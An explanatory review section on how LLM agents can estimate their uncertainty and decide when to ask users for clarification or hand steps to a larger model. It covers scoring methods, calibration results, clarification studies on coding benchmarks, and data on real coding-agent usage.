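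Low confidence in an action doesn't show which kind of help the agent needs. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the model also rate its uncertainty about the request. The rating is 0 if the goal allows exactly one correct solution, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice that the user probably cares about, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask the user whenever the rating reaches a threshold. The paper reports that this worked better than existing approaches on several benchmarks and models.

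### The available scores

Most scores for language models have a close relative among the methods for robots:

| Score | What the system measures | Closest earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How probable the model found the words it wrote | Confidence-based autonomy, KnowNo |
| Entropy | How evenly the model spread its probability over the possible words | The entropy score in FIPER |
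| Agreement | Whether repeated answers to the same text mean the same thing | Sampling many actions from one VLA |
| Stated confidence | The chance of success that the model gives when asked | ThriftyDAgger's estimate of risk |
| Probe | Signs of failure that a small classifier finds in the model's internal features | SAFE |

Agreement among samples from a language model is weaker evidence than agreement in an ensemble. The samples all come from the same weights, so an error in those weights can produce the same wrong answer every time. Stated confidence resembles ThriftyDAgger's risk only in what it is meant to estimate, because a language model's forecasts may never have been compared with results.

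A model writes an action as several tokens, so the system has to combine their probabilities. It can add up the logarithms or average them:

sequence probability score = −Σ log pᵢ

perplexity score = −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and L is the number of tokens. Whether we use the sum or the average can change which action looks more uncertain. A two-token action with token probabilities of 0.6 and 1 has a sum of 0.51 and an average of 0.26. A ten-token action with a probability of 0.9 for every token has a sum of 1.05 and an average of 0.11. The longer action is therefore more uncertain by the sum but less uncertain by the average.

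Repeated samples need different treatment because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning before computing entropy. If five plans are all worded differently, but three delete last year's logs and two delete all logs, the entropy is 2.3 bits over the wordings but only 0.97 bits over the meanings.

### Handing single steps to a larger model

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, used scores like these to decide when a small, cheap model should hand a step to a larger one:

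1. The small model reasons in writing about the situation.
2. It then chooses an action, and the system computes the uncertainty of that choice.
3. If the score is below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise the large model reasons from scratch and chooses an action instead.
4. The small model is back in charge at the next step.

The comparison of scores used the small model Qwen3-80B on 100 ALFWorld tasks. GPT-5.2 judged 1,555 of the 2,411 steps to be sensible and 856 to be mistakes, such as searching the same place again. Entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.710 when computed on the action, but only 0.596 when computed on the written reasoning. For perplexity, the figures were 0.684 and 0.616. Sequence probability fell less, from 0.704 to 0.682, perhaps because a sum over tokens also reflects how long the model reasoned.

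Twelve measures that use repeated samples scored between 0.545 and 0.671 on the action. Sampling probably added little here. An ALFWorld action has to match one of the listed commands exactly, so the token probabilities already show how likely the model is to choose each one.

For the main test, Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold so that the small model would hand over about five steps per run. These are the results with GPT-5.2 as the large model, on 400 ALFWorld tasks and 200 runs of MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal:

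| Who chose the actions | ALFWorld: success | ALFWorld: large-model calls | ALFWorld: cost | MiniGrid: success | MiniGrid: large-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 | 85.5% | 0 |
| Handover by perplexity | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 | 95.0% | 697 |
| Handover at random | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 | 93.0% | 892 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | about $45 | 99.0% | 3,820 |

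On ALFWorld, the perplexity rule matched GPT-5.2 at little more than a third of the cost. But random handovers achieved over two thirds of the same gain, and their 3.8-point shortfall isn't much larger than the random result's standard error of 2.6 points. The case for perplexity is a little stronger on MiniGrid, where the rule did slightly better than random handovers with 22% fewer calls, though it fell short of GPT-5.2 alone.

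Timing may explain why the advantage over random was so small. On ALFWorld, the perplexity rule made most of its calls late, because the small model's perplexity rose as a run went wrong. The CoinRun agent had the same problem when it asked for help only after reaching the wall. Late calls also give the large model more text to process, since each one sends it the whole history of the run.

The score is also less useful when the small model is bad at the task. Llama4-Maverick plays MiniGrid poorly, and when it was the small model, its handovers were spread almost evenly over the run, much like random ones.

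### Stated confidence over long runs

Lin and colleagues tested stated confidence, which needs no access to token probabilities. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and the chance that the whole task would succeed. The researchers compared these forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. The tasks were ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, and HotpotQA, where the agent has at most six steps to look up articles and answer a question.

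In the table, an AUROC above 0.5 means successful runs tended to get higher forecasts than failed ones. The error is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and task | AUROC: stated chance | AUROC: step number | Error early in the run | Error late in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | −10 | +29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | −12 | +42 |
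| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | +30 | +83 |

On ALFWorld, counting steps predicted failure far better than the models' own forecasts did. The runs that Llama rated highly were actually more likely to fail. Multiplying together the model's confidence in each step so far gave better results, 0.732 for Qwen and 0.662 for Llama, but this product shrinks with every step, so it partly reflects the number of steps.

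No score was best everywhere. When Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the runs were so short that the step number was no better than guessing, and both stated forecasts and the product of step confidences ranked the runs better. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen but was more overconfident, by 25 points early and 61 points late, although only 13 steps counted as late.

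All four combinations of model and task became more overconfident towards the end of a run. Successful runs finish early, so the runs still going at step 41 of 50 mostly fail, and the models didn't lower their forecasts enough. Applying the same correction at every step reduced Qwen's overall calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

The models were also highly confident when they made their first mistakes on ALFWorld. Qwen's first mistake came 35% of the way through a run on average, and its average confidence in that action was 0.86. Llama's came 20% of the way through, with an average confidence of 0.84. That was about Llama's usual confidence, so a confidence threshold would hardly have singled out these steps. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, but at most one in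 ten went on to succeed because the detour had used up too many steps.

These tests didn't include token probabilities or repeated samples, so they don't contradict the ReDAct results. Three of the four models were also fairly small, and larger ones may judge long tasks better.

### Asking or assuming in coding agents

A forecast of failure is little use when the instruction leaves something out, because an agent can write good code for the wrong request. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested agents on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, in which the descriptions lacked crucial details. In the paper's two-agent system, one agent explores and edits the code while the other checks the record of that work for missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent.

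A developer's blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), reports that in the study an agent that couldn't ask questions resolved 54.8% of the issues, and one with the full descriptions resolved 70.4%. The pair therefore recovered nearly all of the loss. It asked questions on 69% of the tasks, about three on each.

The pair also seems to have chosen well when to ask. On the tasks where it asked no questions, it succeeded 76.9% of the time, and the agent that couldn't ask succeeded on 77.6% of the same tasks. On the remaining tasks, judging by the figures, asking questions raised the success rate from about 44% to 66%. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair asked questions on 87% of tasks, nearly nine each time, but its overall success rate was the same 69.4%.

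The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the run, after it had committed to an approach, while the pair asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages. Working on the code may keep a single agent from noticing what the instruction lacks, but the second agent also adds computation, which could account for some of the gain.

#### Which questions would change the program?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tested the same method on shorter programming tasks with a list of the questions that an agent ought to ask. They used 419 unclear tasks and 80 clear ones, and allowed five questions per task. The table gives averages over four models:

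| Method | Share of the key questions asked | Share of its questions that were key |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 19.3% | 41.6% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 23.6% | 33.0% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| CONTRA | 38.0% | 45.4% |

Ask-or-Assume missed more than three quarters of the key questions. This is compatible with its good results on SWE-bench, since an agent can often find a missing detail in the existing code or guess it correctly.

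ClarifyGPT asks a clarifying question when several programs written for the same request behave differently. Five out of six of its questions were false alarms by this standard. Programs can behave differently because one has a bug, even if the request is clear, so disagreement again doesn't distinguish a likely mistake from an unclear instruction.

CONTRA starts from a candidate question instead. Suppose the request is to sort a list of names, and the question is whether capital letters matter. The system first checks that the question is relevant and that the request doesn't already answer it. It then writes three programs for the answer "yes" and three for "no", and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, for at least one input, most of the "yes" programs produce one output and most of the "no" programs produce a different one. Requiring a majority reduces the influence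 of a bug in any one program.

This check comes close to measuring the benefit of asking, because an answer that wouldn't change the program isn't worth an interruption. Without the check, GPT-5-mini asked more of the key questions (38.9%, up from 34.6%), but a smaller share of the questions it asked were key (28.0%, down from 36.2%). The method requires the system to write and run many short programs, and doing the same for a change to a large codebase would be much harder.

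### How often a coding agent asks in practice

All of these experiments supply the answers automatically. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), for instance, GPT-4o plays the user and is given the full description of the issue. Real users may be away from the keyboard or unsure of what they want.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

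Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to ask for passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions were probably misses, where the agent should have asked.

Interruptions can't reveal every miss, because users don't always watch. About 20% of the time, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them were still watching.

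Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode affect how often it asks. Claude also classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping. The figures therefore show that the agent asks more on harder tasks, but not whether its questions were worth answering.

### Should the model decide when to ask?

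The best argument for relying on the model is that it can read the instruction. It can notice that a user forgot to give a date and ask for it, which isn't possible with a novelty score or a step counter alone. Developers can also train this ability. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards an agent for questions that help identify what the user wants, rather than for questions that merely sound polite. The results with two agents suggest that giving the job to a separate model also helps.

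The main argument against it is that a model may miss an ambiguity entirely. If it takes "old" to mean older than a month and never considers another reading, its request uncertainty will be low and all its samples may agree. On Scale AI's benchmark *HiL Bench*, agents did much worse when information was missing, even though they could ask for it. Given full information, they solved 80% to 90% of the problems at least once in three attempts. With some of it missing and a tool for asking a human, they solved about 30% at best. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, also concludes that agents lack robust ways to recognise what is missing and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption.

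The model's judgement therefore seems more useful for finding gaps in an instruction than for predicting its own mistakes.

A system can require approval for every irreversible action, which works even when the model is confidently wrong. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so this rule would interrupt about once in 125 actions. But the system has to recognise which actions are irreversible, which is easy for an email and harder for a script that has a harmless-sounding name but deletes a database.
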